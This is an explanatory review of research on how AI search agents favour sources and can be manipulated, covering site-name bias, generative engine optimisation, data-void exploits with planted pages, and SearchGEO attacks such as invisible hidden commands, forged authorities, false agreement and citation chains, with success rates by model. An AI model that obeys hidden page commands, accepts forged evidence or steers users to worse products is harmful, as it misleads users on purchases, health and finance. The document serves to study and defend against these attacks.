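Song and colleagues first used a language model to judge which of the user's requirements each result met. The model was given the title and snippet with source names removed, and its judgments matched those of human annotators about as closely as the annotators' judgments matched each other. Two results formed a matched pair if they came from different sites and met exactly the same requirements.

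They also had to rule out the effect of position, since a model may favour whatever comes first. They ran each list of results in every rotation, so a list of ten took ten runs and each result appeared once in every place. They then compared the results in pairs. For each place in the list, they checked whether the agent selected each of the two results when it appeared there. If the agent selected only one, that result's site won the comparison. If it selected both or neither, the comparison was a tie.

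Counting wins would still be unfair, because a site that mostly met weak opponents would look strong. Song and colleagues corrected for this with the *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical method for ranking competitors who have not all played each other. It gives each site a rating, β, and chooses the ratings that best explain all the wins, losses and ties together. The average site has a rating of 0. Against it, a site's wins, ties and losses are in the ratio

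e^β : ν · e^(β/2) : 1

where ν controls how common ties are. The site's preference score, τ, is its chance of winning minus its chance of losing:

τ = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + ν · e^(β/2))

For example, if ν is 2, a site with β = 0.4 has a win-to-tie-to-loss ratio of 1.49 : 2.44 : 1, so it wins 30.2% of comparisons, ties 49.5% and loses 20.3%. Its preference score is 0.10, meaning that the agent selects its items 10 percentage points more often than an average site's, even though both meet the user's requirements equally well.

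Every agent preferred some sites and avoided others in all three domains. Song and colleagues looked most closely at the four most frequent sites in each domain, which made 144 combinations of site and model. The preference was statistically significant in 110 of them, with a median score of +15 points for preferred sites and −18 for avoided ones. Preferences were mostly similar across agents. All 12 preferred Walmart, by 11 to 25 points, but only two preferred Target, another general retailer. Ten preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia. GPT-5.4-nano avoided Amazon and eBay, which other models preferred.

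To measure the harm to users, Song and colleagues counted *inversions*, in which an agent selects a product that meets fewer of the user's requirements and leaves out one that meets more. Suppose someone asks for a password manager that works on phones, has open-source code and costs less than $30 a year. If one product meets all three requirements and another meets only two, selecting only the second is an inversion. The count covered pairs of search results where one item met exactly one requirement fewer than the other and the agent selected only one of them.

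| Site offering the worse item | Site offering the better item | Median inversion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

When both sites had neutral names, the agents chose the worse item about one time in five. This rose to two in three when the worse item was on a site with a preferred name and the better item was on a site with an avoided one. In most models, the avoided name had the larger effect. They chose the worse item more often when it was on a neutral site and the better item was on an avoided one than when it was on a preferred site and the better item was on a neutral one.

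A "worse" item is worse only by the requirements stated in the request. A user might reasonably prefer a shop with easy returns but not think to mention it. Song and colleagues also used the same runs to label sites as preferred or avoided and to count inversions, so any hidden advantage of a site's items would affect both the labels and the counts. The inversion rates alone therefore can't show that the agents were reacting to the site's name.

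### Hiding and swapping the source

In the first of two further experiments that directly tested the effect of a source's name, Song and colleagues showed the agents the same lists of results with addresses and source names removed, then with the addresses restored, then with both restored. Restoring both raised the scores of preferred sites by 5.8 points on average and lowered those of avoided sites by 5.9. Almost all of the change came from the address, which accounted for over 80% of the increase in the gap between preferred and avoided sites in nine of eleven models.

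The other experiment used matched pairs of items, one from a site the agents preferred and one from a site they avoided, and swapped their sources without changing the titles or text. Each item appeared under both sources and in both positions. In all 12 models and all three domains, agents chose an item more often when it carried the preferred source. The increase was largest for shopping, where it ranged from 19 points for GPT-5.4-nano to 65 for Llama-4-Maverick. It ranged from 9 to 21 points for academic papers and from 2.5 to 24 for accommodation, where it was not statistically significant for three models.

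The swap is better evidence that the source affects the choice, because the items themselves stay the same. The effect is larger than in the hiding experiment, but the two are hard to compare. In the swap, the agent chose between only two items, which the researchers picked from opposite ends of the scale. In a list of ten results, other differences between the items also affect the choice.

### How a model learns the preference, and what reduces it

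Training may be one cause. Companies often train models by showing them pairs of answers and rewarding the better one. If the better product usually comes from the same shop, the model can learn to recognise the shop instead of comparing the products. Song and colleagues tested this on three small models using direct preference optimisation, a standard method of this kind. They invented pairs of shops and put one shop's name on the better product in 80% of 5,000 training examples. When the trained models then had to choose between products that met the request equally well, they chose that shop in 70–75% of cases. When its name had been on the better product in only 20% of the examples, they chose it in 25–29% of cases. After an even split, they chose it close to 50% of the time.

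The same method can weaken an existing preference. Before training, the three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress in 54–63% of equal pairs. Training in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time brought this down to 50–52%. But after training in which Amazon had the better product only 20% of the time, the models chose it in just 18–25% of cases, so a company that overcorrects a preference would create a new one.

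These experiments show that training can produce source preference. Song and colleagues could not inspect the training data of commercial models, so they could not confirm that training produced those models' preferences.

Missing information also affects which shop an agent chooses. When a user set a price limit but the search result gave no price, some agents justified choosing the shop they preferred by saying that it was usually cheap. Song and colleagues took pairs of products that met the same requirements, one from a preferred shop and one from an avoided shop, and tried three remedies: adding the same suitable price to both products, telling the agent that a shop's address has nothing to do with its prices, or telling it that the avoided shop was usually cheap. An agent with no preference between the shops would choose each product 50% of the time.

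| Model | Chose preferred shop | After adding the price | After "address is irrelevant" | After "avoided shop is cheap" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Telling the agent to ignore the address had almost no effect, much like asking for impartiality in Khan and colleagues' news test. Telling it that the avoided shop was cheap worked better, but this requires knowing beforehand which shop the agent avoids, and the statement may be false. Adding the price is the most honest remedy, and it helped the two small models most. Qwen3.5-27B stayed almost as biased as before, so a missing price can't be the main reason for its preference.

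It may be reasonable for an agent to prefer some sources over others. If a search result shows everything the user cares about, the shop's name should not matter. But a result for a password manager can't show whether the company stores passwords safely, and its text may be false. The source's reputation is then one of the few things the agent can use to judge the product. An agent that ignored sources would have to rely on each page's description of itself, which a manipulator controls. Khan and colleagues also decline to call source preferences good or bad in general.

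### When the source is unfamiliar

Most of the experiments above used famous names. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) instead invented both the facts and the sources, so the models could not have already learned about them. They showed 13 models two tables about a fictional person, place or product that disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, and asked which version was right. The invented sources were government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media users.

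To isolate the effect of the source, the researchers recorded the probability that a model assigned to each answer when the tables had no sources, then added the sources and measured the change. If an answer's probability rises from 50% to 60% when it comes from a government agency and its rival comes from a social media user, the model's preference for the agency is 10 percentage points. The researchers tested 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables, each in both orders.

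All 13 models preferred a table with any source to one without. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Every model tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations over those with smaller ones, and social media users with more followers over those with fewer. Most models also slightly favoured people with academic titles.

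The agencies and newspapers in this experiment did not exist. Schuster and colleagues gave the models only an official-sounding name, and that was enough to change their answers. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models chose it less than half the time, even though nothing in the tables showed which version was true.

Repetition could overturn the ranking. When the same social media user's table appeared twice and the government agency's once, all 13 models sided with the social media user. Repeating the table moved the probabilities by 30 points on average, nearly as much as the 34 points Schuster and colleagues measured when two different users supplied the repeated table. When they showed the table only once but named both users above it, the effect was 6 points, and the models stayed with the agency. The models were therefore responding mainly to the repeated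 text, and hardly at all to the number of people behind it. An agent searching the web may see the same claim on several pages that all copied it from one place.

Prompting the models to weigh the credibility of sources and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning, a round of extra training, worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and added a prompt about credibility. In the conflict between government agencies and social media users, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. It's unclear whether these results would hold for web pages, which rarely repeat each other word for word. The models also had to pick an answer without first writing out any reasoning, and a model that reasons first might notice that two tables are identical.

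When asked which source was more credible, these models did not always answer in line with their behaviour. In 139 of 195 combinations of model and source comparison, their answers showed a stronger preference in the same direction as their behaviour, but in 38 they showed a significant preference in the opposite direction. Khan and colleagues found a similar mismatch. A company that tests its agent by asking it to rate websites may therefore misjudge how the agent behaves in a real search.

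### Which cues a site can fake

These experiments identify several cues, some much harder to fake than others. A page's wording and layout, not counted here, can also affect how often AI systems cite it.

| Cue | Who controls it | What faking it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Stated followers, circulation, age or academic title | The page's author | Typing a false figure or title |
| Official-sounding name | The page's author | Choosing the name |
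| Details the user asked for, such as a price | The page's author | Typing a false detail |
| Repetition of a claim | Anyone who can publish pages | Publishing the claim again |
| Exact web address of a well-known site | The owner of the domain | Taking over the domain, or getting content onto the site |
| Reputation in the model's training text | Everyone who has written about the site | Publishing many false reviews before the model's training |

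The credentials are easy to fake because the page's author supplies them. Untrustworthy sites can display a follower count as easily as trustworthy ones, so it fails Edelman's test for privacy seals unless the agent checks it. These experiments gave the models little chance to check. Schuster and colleagues provided no search tool, Loru and colleagues' agents read only the outlet's own pages, and Song and colleagues' agents could not open any page. A deployed agent could look up a circulation figure or search for a named government agency, a search that could expose a forged institutional page. The experiments don't test whether agents would make these checks without being told to.

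A site's reputation in training text is much harder to fake, since it depends on what many other people have written over the years. However, Yang and Menczer warn that bad actors could create fake websites that review news sources, in the hope that a future model learns from them, though they did not test this. This would be slow and uncertain, because the manipulator has to wait for a new model and can't be sure that its developer will use the pages. But it could affect every later search, including those where the agent never sees the fake reviews.

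The web address is the most reassuring cue in these results, because it strongly influenced the agents and nobody else can use Walmart's exact address. But Song and colleagues restored the source names only after the addresses, so their experiment doesn't show how much a trusted name would influence agents on an unknown domain. A manipulator may also not need the exact address, since five of nine models confused aldf.com with aldf.org even though nobody was trying to mislead them.

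A web address identifies only the site, not the person who wrote the page. Many independent sellers offer their goods under Amazon's address, so a dishonest seller can benefit from Amazon's reputation by opening an account there, similar to site reputation abuse in web search.

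## Pages written to be cited, and topics with no reliable pages

A manipulator who can't get onto a trusted site can publish on their own site, where they control every word. But a new site has no reputation that a model could have learned. They can try to make up for this by writing the page so that models are more likely to cite it, or by choosing a question that no reliable page answers. The evidence is much stronger for the second approach.

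### The experiment that named GEO

*GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a site owner could gain a larger share of an AI-written answer by editing a page that the system had already found. For each query, the researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old, the text of Google's top five results and had it write an answer with citations. A language model then rewrote one of the five pages, picked at random, and the researchers compared the new answers with the old ones. They tried nine styles of rewriting on 1,000 test queries.

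Their main measure gives a page credit for each sentence that cites it, with more credit for long sentences and for early ones:

visibility(*c*) = Σ |*s*| · e^(−pos(*s*)/*n*) / Σ |*s*|

*c* is the page. The sum on top covers the sentences that cite it, and the sum below covers every sentence in the answer. |*s*| is the number of words in a sentence, pos(*s*) is its place in the answer, and *n* is the number of sentences. The paper doesn't define *n*, but this is the natural reading. If several pages support one sentence, each gets an equal share of its words. In an answer with four sentences of equal length, a password manager's page that supports the first sentence scores 2.1 times as much as a page that supports the last. The researchers then scaled the scores so that the five pages' shares add up to 100%, so one page can gain only if others lose.

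For a second measure, subjective impression, GPT-3.5 rated seven qualities of each citation, such as its relevance and how likely a user was to click on it. Aggarwal and colleagues rescaled these ratings to match the first measure.

| Rewriting | Share of visibility | Change | Subjective impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | – | 19.3 |
| Adding keywords from the query | 17.7 | −8% | 20.2 |
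| Unusual words | 20.5 | +6% | 20.4 |
| Authoritative tone | 21.3 | +10% | 22.9 |
| Simpler language | 22.0 | +14% | 20.5 |
| Technical terms | 22.7 | +18% | 21.4 |
| Citing sources | 24.6 | +27% | 21.9 |
| More fluent prose | 24.7 | +28% | 21.9 |
| Adding statistics | 25.2 | +31% | 23.7 |
| Adding quotations | 27.2 | +41% | 24.7 |

Keyword stuffing, a staple of early web spam, reduced a page's share of the answer. Quotations raised it most, and that result is the basis for the paper's widely repeated claim that GEO can raise visibility by "up to 40%". Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, complains that people often present this figure as a promise of a high ranking in ChatGPT. The gain was 7.9 percentage points of one answer's weighted text, for a page the model had already been given. The experiment did not measure clicks.

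When the researchers added citations to all five pages at once, the page Google ranked fifth gained 115.1% and the page it ranked first lost 30.3%. Adding statistics or quotations had similar effects. The fifth page probably started with a small share, so doubling it may not have taken much text. Aggarwal and colleagues present this as good news for small businesses that can't compete with large companies in ordinary search, but it would equally help the owner of a fake password manager's website.

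They also tried some of the methods on Perplexity, a commercial AI search service. Adding quotations to a page raised its share of visibility by about a fifth. Adding statistics raised it by only 9% but improved the subjective score by 37%. According to Martinez, they used 200 examples in this test and uploaded the pages as files, so Perplexity did not have to find them either.

### Whether the gains hold up

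Later tests have mostly found smaller effects, or none. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested nine methods of rewriting pages, including seven from the GEO paper, on about 1,900 queries in six areas. It measured how many places earlier the model cited a page after the rewrite. With GPT-4o-mini, only 3 of the 54 combinations of method and area showed a statistically significant improvement, all of them for retail products or video games. None of the GEO paper's styles achieved this alone. Two methods did, one mixing seven styles and the other adding a machine-written summary at the top of the page. None of the nine methods worked with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

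In question answering, adding statistics to pages made GPT-4o-mini cite them later, by 0.53 places for general web questions and 0.80 places for debates. Moving a retail product to the top of the list that the model received raised it by 2.77 places, while the best rewrite raised it by 0.36. The gains from rewriting shrank towards zero as more competing pages adopted the same method.

Puerto and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of measure, since a model can write more about a page without citing it earlier. This explains part of the disagreement. They also suggest that the GEO paper's position-adjusted scores support their findings, but this is unconvincing because those scores rose for eight of the nine methods.

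*What Gets Cited* (2026) reports 252,000 trials on six models, including GPT-5.2. Each trial gave a model two sources and recorded which one it cited first. Being listed first multiplied a source's odds of being cited first by at least 1,795 in every model. Part of this effect is trivial, because a model that works through its sources in order will cite the first one first. Stating a price multiplied the odds by at least 6, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 86%.

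All these experiments gave the model its sources. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) notes that most GEO research does the same, keeping the set of candidate pages fixed. In real use, the page must first be found:

P(cited) = P(search) · P(retrieved, given a search) · P(cited, given retrieval)

Suppose rewriting a page raises its chance of being cited once retrieved from 20% to 25%, but lowers its chance of being retrieved from 50% to 35%. If the agent always searches, the page's overall chance of being cited falls from 10% to 8.75%, although a test that gives the agent a fixed set of sources would show a 25% relative improvement.

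*SAGEO Arena* (2026) tested rewritten pages in a system with its own retrieval and ranking stages, and found that changing only the main text often lowered a page's rank. Martinez puts the average loss at about 9% for presence in the top 20 results and 6% for final citations. This fits Chen and Koudas's finding that retrieval explained far more of the variation in ChatGPT's citations than a page's own properties did.

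Site owners can also mistake noise for success. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) found that the margin of uncertainty around a site's share of citations in OpenAI's search product was commonly 5 to 7 percentage points wide, so an owner who sees a five-point rise after editing a page can't conclude much from it. It also criticises the GEO paper for giving no such margins, though the GEO paper's averages cover many queries and five runs, so they should be steadier than one site's figures. Martinez describes a website that optimised some of its pages and saw visits from ChatGPT rise 5.7-fold in total. Visits to the pages it hadn't changed also rose 3.5-fold, because ChatGPT was growing.

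However, tests of fixed styles may understate what a determined manipulator could achieve. *E-GEO* (2025) used shopping queries to compare 15 hand-written methods with a program that kept revising its own rewriting instructions. The program beat all 15 by a wide margin, and its style of rewriting worked across different products and five AI systems. But in the 45 studies, Martinez found no technique that had a stable, lasting effect on whether several platforms find a page. Even GPT-5.2 has had several successors, so it is unclear how far any of these results apply to the newest models.

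### The same edits on honest and dishonest pages

Martinez points out that the GEO experiment did not strictly require the statistics and references it added to be true. In one example, the model rewriting an article about robots and jobs added a claim that robotic involvement had risen by a "staggering" 70% in a decade. The example gives no source for the 70% figure, and the article's visibility rose by 65.5%.

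A dishonest company can cite a figure from an invented security audit just as an honest company can cite one from a real audit, so any advantage from adding a specific, sourced figure to a page goes to both. If anything, the dishonest company has more freedom, since it can choose the figure that sounds best.

A confident tone is easy to fake but doesn't seem to help much. Aggarwal and colleagues found no significant improvement from it overall, although it worked best on debates and historical questions. Martinez also cites an experiment by Wan and colleagues (2024) in which models favoured pages that answered the question directly, even though a direct answer can be wrong. The models often gave directness more weight than scientific references or a neutral tone.

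Martinez proposes four tests for an acceptable edit. The facts must stay true, the evidence must be real, the text must not contain hidden commands to the model, and the page must disclose its commercial purpose and treat competitors fairly. An agent can look for hidden commands in the page itself, but it has to consult other sources to verify evidence such as a claimed audit.

### Lists that rank their own publisher first

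A common page of this kind is the self-published "best of" list. For example, a password manager company writes an article on the ten best password managers and ranks its own product first. Such a list is useful to an AI agent because it closely matches the user's question, names the competitors, and gives the prices and features needed for a comparison. The agent may also see only a snippet, which might not show that the publisher makes the top-ranked product.

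Good and bad companies can both rank their own products first, so such a ranking fails Edelman's test for privacy seals. It should not raise anyone's confidence, even if the company sincerely believes that its product is the best. The ranking may still be useful for facts that an agent can check, such as a competitor's price.

BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* reports a December 2025 study by the marketing firm Ahrefs, in which ChatGPT relied on blogs and lists about 67% of the time when making recommendations. Ahrefs considered a third of these sources to be on low-authority domains. The figures BGR reports don't show how many of the lists ranked their own publisher first.

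Nearly 80% of the more than 1,000 blog posts in the study had been updated that year, and BGR concludes that recency mattered most. We can't conclude that without knowing how many of the posts ChatGPT didn't use were equally recent. But recency may well help, because ChatGPT often adds the current year to its searches. If it does help, a site owner could benefit from refreshing a list without checking anything in it.

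BGR also describes companies that pay consultants to spread self-serving posts across many sites. Its examples, taken from a BBC report, include hair transplant clinics and firms selling gold for retirement accounts. A customer misled about either could lose far more than someone who buys a bad password manager.

### Questions that nobody reliable has answered

Thomas Germain, who wrote the BBC report, demonstrated the problem by falsely presenting himself as the champion hot-dog eater among journalists. Chatbots repeated the claim. He did not have to outrank a better source, because there is no established ranking of journalists by hot-dog eating.

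A *data void* is a search term or question for which little or no reliable content exists. It may be harmless until someone fills it with false content. Data voids may become more common as people ask longer and more specific questions. According to BGR, Google has said that about 15% of searches in 2025 had never been made before, though a new question can have a well-documented answer.

In 2019, Golebiewski and boyd described five ways to exploit data voids in ordinary web search. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues tested all five on AI systems, using harmless made-up content, in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026).

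| Method | Why reliable pages are missing | Case from web search | Invented topic in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | Reporters have not yet established the facts | False posts blamed left-wing groups for the 2017 mass shooting in Sutherland Springs | All small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow are red |
| New terms | Only the people who coined the phrase have written about it | White nationalists published pages for the phrase "black-on-white crime" | "Algorithmic sanctuary zones", places without sensors or tracking |
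| Outdated terms | Reliable writers have moved on to other words | Hostile writers gave "social justice" a new, mocking meaning | "Heart balm actions", an old kind of lawsuit, return as emotional-security claims |
| Fragmented concepts | Reliable pages use another name for the same thing | In 2018, "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" led to different groups of pages | "Dual proof login shielding", meaning two-factor authentication |
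| Problematic queries | Reliable sources seldom answer questions that assume a conspiracy | "Did the Holocaust happen?" led to pages by Holocaust deniers | Governments use 5G towers to move people to rural areas |

All five depend on people searching for particular terms, so the manipulator has to spread those terms first. Guerra and colleagues call this step *priming*. They give the example of political speakers who urged American church groups to look up a tax bill for themselves instead of trusting the news. People who follow this advice feel they have investigated independently, but the speaker's choice of words largely determines what they find.

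A results page with a few blogs and forums and no familiar names is a common warning sign of a data void. An AI-written answer can also hide that sign from the reader.

### One planted page in each of 56 voids

Guerra and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi drafted 90 false claims about business, health, law, politics and technology. They checked that ChatGPT could find little or nothing about each one, discarded any that might cause harm, and kept 56. They then used ChatGPT to write one professional-looking web page of 700 to 1,000 words for each claim. Every page contained distinctive made-up details, so the researchers could recognise its content even in an answer that gave no link.

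They also wanted to know whether GEO helps in a data void. They collected 15 page features that might affect citation from earlier work, and looked for them in thousands of pages connected with 282 difficult research questions. ChatGPT's web interface exposed a record of which pages it had retrieved and cited, which the researchers reported to OpenAI. Accurate technical terms, statistics and in-text citations were each associated with higher odds of both retrieval and citation. Safety advice was associated only with higher odds of retrieval, and an early summary only with higher odds of citation. The researchers used these five features in the main experiment.

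Fluent prose was associated with lower odds of both, whereas it raised visibility by 28% in the GEO paper. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Aggarwal and colleagues measured the effect of editing the same page, while Guerra and colleagues compared different pages, and the fluent ones may have differed in other ways.

In the main experiment, the researchers put 46 pages online with all five features and 10 with none. They also varied the sites' visibility, meaning how easily a search engine could find them. Twenty pages went on a domain that was more than six years old and had links from elsewhere. Another 21 went on new sites that the researchers submitted to Google by hand, and 15 went on new sites that they left for search engines to discover.

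Twenty-five days after launch, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini-3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, and got 504 responses. The planted page appeared in 156 of them, or 31%. Of these, 144 repeated the page's content and linked to it, 5 repeated the content without a link, and 7 only listed the link.

| Visibility of the site | Pages | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro | All three |
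|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 78.3% | 38.3% | 51.7% | 56.1% |
| Medium | 21 | 14.3% | 42.9% | 30.2% | 29.1% |
| Low | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without the low-visibility sites, the rate was 42.3%. Of the 41 pages on the other sites, 33 appeared in at least one of their nine responses. So a lack of reliable pages on a topic wasn't enough by itself, because the search system still had to find the page. Gemini relied most on the established domain, perhaps because it searches through Google. For ChatGPT, a new site that Google had indexed worked about as well as an old one.

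Breaking news was the most successful of the five methods. Its pages appeared in 49% of responses, compared with 33% for new terms, 29% for outdated terms, 27% for fragmented concepts and 19% for problematic queries. One page claimed that green jackets at a New Delhi summit were coordinated political branding, and it appeared in all nine responses. The page about 5G towers never appeared, although it was also on the high-visibility domain. Guerra and colleagues suggest that systems favour recent pages about a real event and treat conspiratorial questions with more caution, but they did not test either explanation.

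The user's wording made little difference. The planted page appeared in 34% of responses to excited questions, 31% to neutral ones and 28% to sceptical ones. Adding more of the manipulator's vocabulary to the neutral questions raised the rate to 39%, so people who have picked up more of a false story are somewhat more likely to see it confirmed.

A response counted as a success for the attacker even if it called the planted claim unconfirmed. Of the 149 responses that cited or used planted content, only 40 (26.8%) included a warning. The other 109 make up 21.6% of all 504 responses, which is a better estimate of how often a user would have read the false claim without any sign of doubt. Sceptical wording helped more with warnings, which appeared in 41% of responses with planted content when the question was sceptical and 16% when it was neutral.

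### What 56 voids cannot settle

The experiment found no clear effect from the five writing features, the choice of system or the tone of the question. Guerra and colleagues say that their data rule out large effects, such as halving the odds of success, but not smaller ones. Even that may be too confident for the writing features, because only ten pages lacked them, some voids were much easier to exploit than others for unknown reasons, and the study used a type of approximate statistical method that tends to understate uncertainty. The safest conclusion is that the features were not necessary and that any benefit was hard to detect.

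It is much clearer that visibility matters, but the experiment doesn't show what makes a page visible. The established domain was older, had more links and got its pages indexed automatically. The experiment changed all of these together, so a manipulator wouldn't know which of them to pay for.

The 31% figure also isn't an estimate of how often people come across planted content, because every question contained the planted term or claim, as if priming had already succeeded. A parent who asks which supplements are safe for children is much less likely to reach a page about one invented supplement than a parent who asks about it by name. On the other hand, only one page supported each claim, and several fake sites making the same claim might be more convincing.

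Guerra and colleagues did not run the same test on topics with plenty of reliable pages, so they can't say how much the lack of such pages contributed to their results. They also didn't test whether an agent would act on a planted claim by buying or installing something.

### Pro-Kremlin sites: volume or voids?

Several popular chatbots have cited websites that spread Kremlin disinformation, and researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that a network floods the web with so many pages that some turn up in searches or in a model's training text, which is known as LLM grooming. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025) argues instead that chatbots cite pro-Kremlin pages because they find few alternatives on questions where reliable sources have published little, which are called data voids.

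The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Search companies need to detect and remove the network if volume is the cause, but if the cause is voids, reliable publishers can fill them and a chatbot can say that it has found only weak sources.

The experiment in Abu Dhabi makes the second explanation more plausible, because a single page was often enough to influence an answer when nothing else addressed the question. But it doesn't show that volume is useless. A network that publishes on thousands of subjects is more likely to have a page on any given topic that reliable sources don't cover. Repetition might also help a claim compete with reliable sources, as it did in Schuster and colleagues' experiment. Alyukov and colleagues' study was observational, so it can't rule out that volume contributed either.

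Large numbers of pages are becoming easier to produce. According to *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026), the ad-measurement company DoubleVerify found more than five times as many sites with low-quality AI-generated content in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. It also found that monthly ad requests from these sites rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September.

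Traffic to these sites only quadrupled over the same year, so the average site had fewer visits. The figures come from a company that stands to profit when advertisers worry about such sites, and part of the increase could reflect better detection. They also describe sites that earn money from advertisements, which may publish false claims just to attract visitors, without trying to steer an AI agent towards any product or opinion.

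## Forged authority and false agreement between sources

In a data void, a planted page succeeds partly because nothing contradicts it. But a question about password managers brings up plenty of genuine reviews, so an invented product has to look at least as well supported as the real products. The manipulator can forge an authority that recommends it, or make several sources appear to agree. The second trick is older than AI. *GEOHunter* (2026), which maps a real GEO network, notes that paid promotion has long relied on many seemingly independent sources to persuade human readers.

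SearchGEO, the test system that Chen and colleagues built, compares both tricks with cruder ones.

### Fake pages among real search results

SearchGEO assumes an honest user and an attacker who can publish pages on the open web. The attacker can't change the search engine's ranking, publish on government sites or Wikipedia, or see the agent's instructions and memory. But the attacker does have a large advantage, because at least one planted page comes back whenever the agent searches for the user's question or something close to it.

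The researchers wrote 44 questions, 11 each about health, finance, law and consumer technology (including password managers). For each question, they also wrote a reference answer and invented a product or service for the attacker to promote. They saved real Google results for the question and for likely follow-up searches. When an agent searched, a program called a search proxy returned up to ten of these saved results, with fake pages in place of the top result or the top three. If the agent's search was too different from the saved ones, the proxy ran a live Google search and left the results unchanged.

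This last rule probably makes the test easier for careful agents. An agent that looked up an invented brand might find no trace of it and become suspicious. But a real manipulator could also publish pages about the brand, and these would be the only pages about it.

GPT-5.4-mini wrote the fake pages to match the depth and tone of the real results. The background facts were true, and only the claim about the invented product was false. Human reviewers then removed signs of machine writing and replaced any invented name that belonged to a real product.

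Each of the 13 models answered every question once with clean results and once under each of six attacks. This made 308 cases per model, 264 of them with an attack. GPT-5.4-mini also judged the answers, on three measures:

- The attack success rate counts a recommendation even if it comes with a caveat such as "consult a doctor".
- The output shift score, from 0 to 1, measures how far an answer has moved from the reference answer towards the attacker's aim.
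- The stealth score, also from 0 to 1, measures how credible the answer looks to a judge that doesn't know whether an attack took place.

GPT-5.4-mini therefore wrote the fake pages and judged the answers in a test where it came second. Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 judge a sample of its answers again, and the two judges agreed every time. Claude Opus 4.7 also rewrote a sample of the fake pages, which changed at most one of GPT-5.4-mini's 308 results. This second check is weak because GPT-5.4-mini resisted nearly all the fakes anyway, so it doesn't show how a more vulnerable model would respond to fakes in a different style.

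### Which fakes worked

| Attack | What the agent receives | Fake results | Average success | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden command | A harmless page with invisible text telling the agent to recommend the product | 1 | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden claim | The same page, with invisible text giving false evidence for the product | 1 | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Misleading snippet | A snippet that praises the product, above a page that never mentions it | 1 | 1.2% | 4.5% |
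| Forged authority | A source with invented credentials, such as a study in a made-up journal | 1 | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| False agreement | Three kinds of source, such as an institution, a forum and a news site, that support the product without citing each other | 3 | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Citation chain | An authority, a review that cites it, and a forum post that cites both | 3 | 37.2% | 75.0% |

Chen and colleagues argue that safety training has taught models to refuse commands found in web pages, but not to question evidence. The best support comes from Gemini-3-Flash, which obeyed hidden commands in 2.3% of cases but accepted false evidence hidden in the same places in 18.2%. For most other models both rates were close to zero, so the comparison depends heavily on this one model.

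Forged authority worked in about one case in seven, even though the institutions were all invented. The researchers ruled out impersonating real ones, and a fake that used a famous name might do better. Other experiments suggest that models check credentials poorly. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that a false claim swayed models far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it was presented as the user's own belief. Claims that appeared to be the official output of a lookup tool were particularly influential. This may matter for agents, since everything they read on the web reaches them through a tool.

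Impressive statistics can make a weak source more influential, even if the numbers are impossible. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), adding a valid method and statistics turned the weakest of four sources into the dominant one, and adding impossible statistics had nearly the same effect. All six models criticised every flawed claim when they reviewed it on its own. When the same claims appeared alongside other sources, the models questioned them far less often, and usually endorsed the source even when they did.

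The citation chain was the most successful attack on average, even though two of its three sources depend on the first and so add little evidence. It did at least as well as false agreement on all ten non-Gemini models. Chen and colleagues infer that most models tend to recommend an unfamiliar product only when an authority backs the agreement. This is plausible, but the two attacks used different pages, so something other than the citations may have caused the gap.

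Citation chains succeeded in 65.7% of consumer technology cases, compared with 42.0% in law, 23.1% in health and 18.2% in finance, so a fake password manager should be easier to promote this way than a fake financial product.

The differences between models were larger still. Across all six attacks, success rates ranged from 0.0% for Claude-Sonnet-4.6 and 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini to 31.4% for Gemini-3-Flash. No successes in 264 cases would normally mean a true rate below about 1%, but the cases reuse the same 44 questions, so the uncertainty is greater.

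Claude-Sonnet-4.6 often pointed out that some results looked coordinated, then answered using the others. GPT-5.4-mini averaged only 1.4 searches per case and seems to have relied mostly on its training. Searching more did not in itself protect a model. Gemini-3-Flash searched more than Claude-Sonnet-4.6 (2.7 times per case compared with 2.3) but had the worst result.

### Several sources, or one source several times

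False agreement shows the agent three fake results and forged authority shows it only one, so false agreement might work better simply because the agent reads more fake text. Chen and colleagues tested this on Gemini-3-Flash by varying the number of fake results and their position in the list. False agreement succeeded in 39% of cases with one fake source, 55% with two and 77% with three. The citation chain followed the same pattern. Showing the same forged authority two or three times made no clear difference.

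The sources' position in the list made no clear difference either. Three agreeing sources succeeded in 77.3% of cases at the top, 63.6% in the middle and 76.7% at the bottom. But each figure comes from only about 44 cases, so the experiment could easily miss a real difference of ten points.

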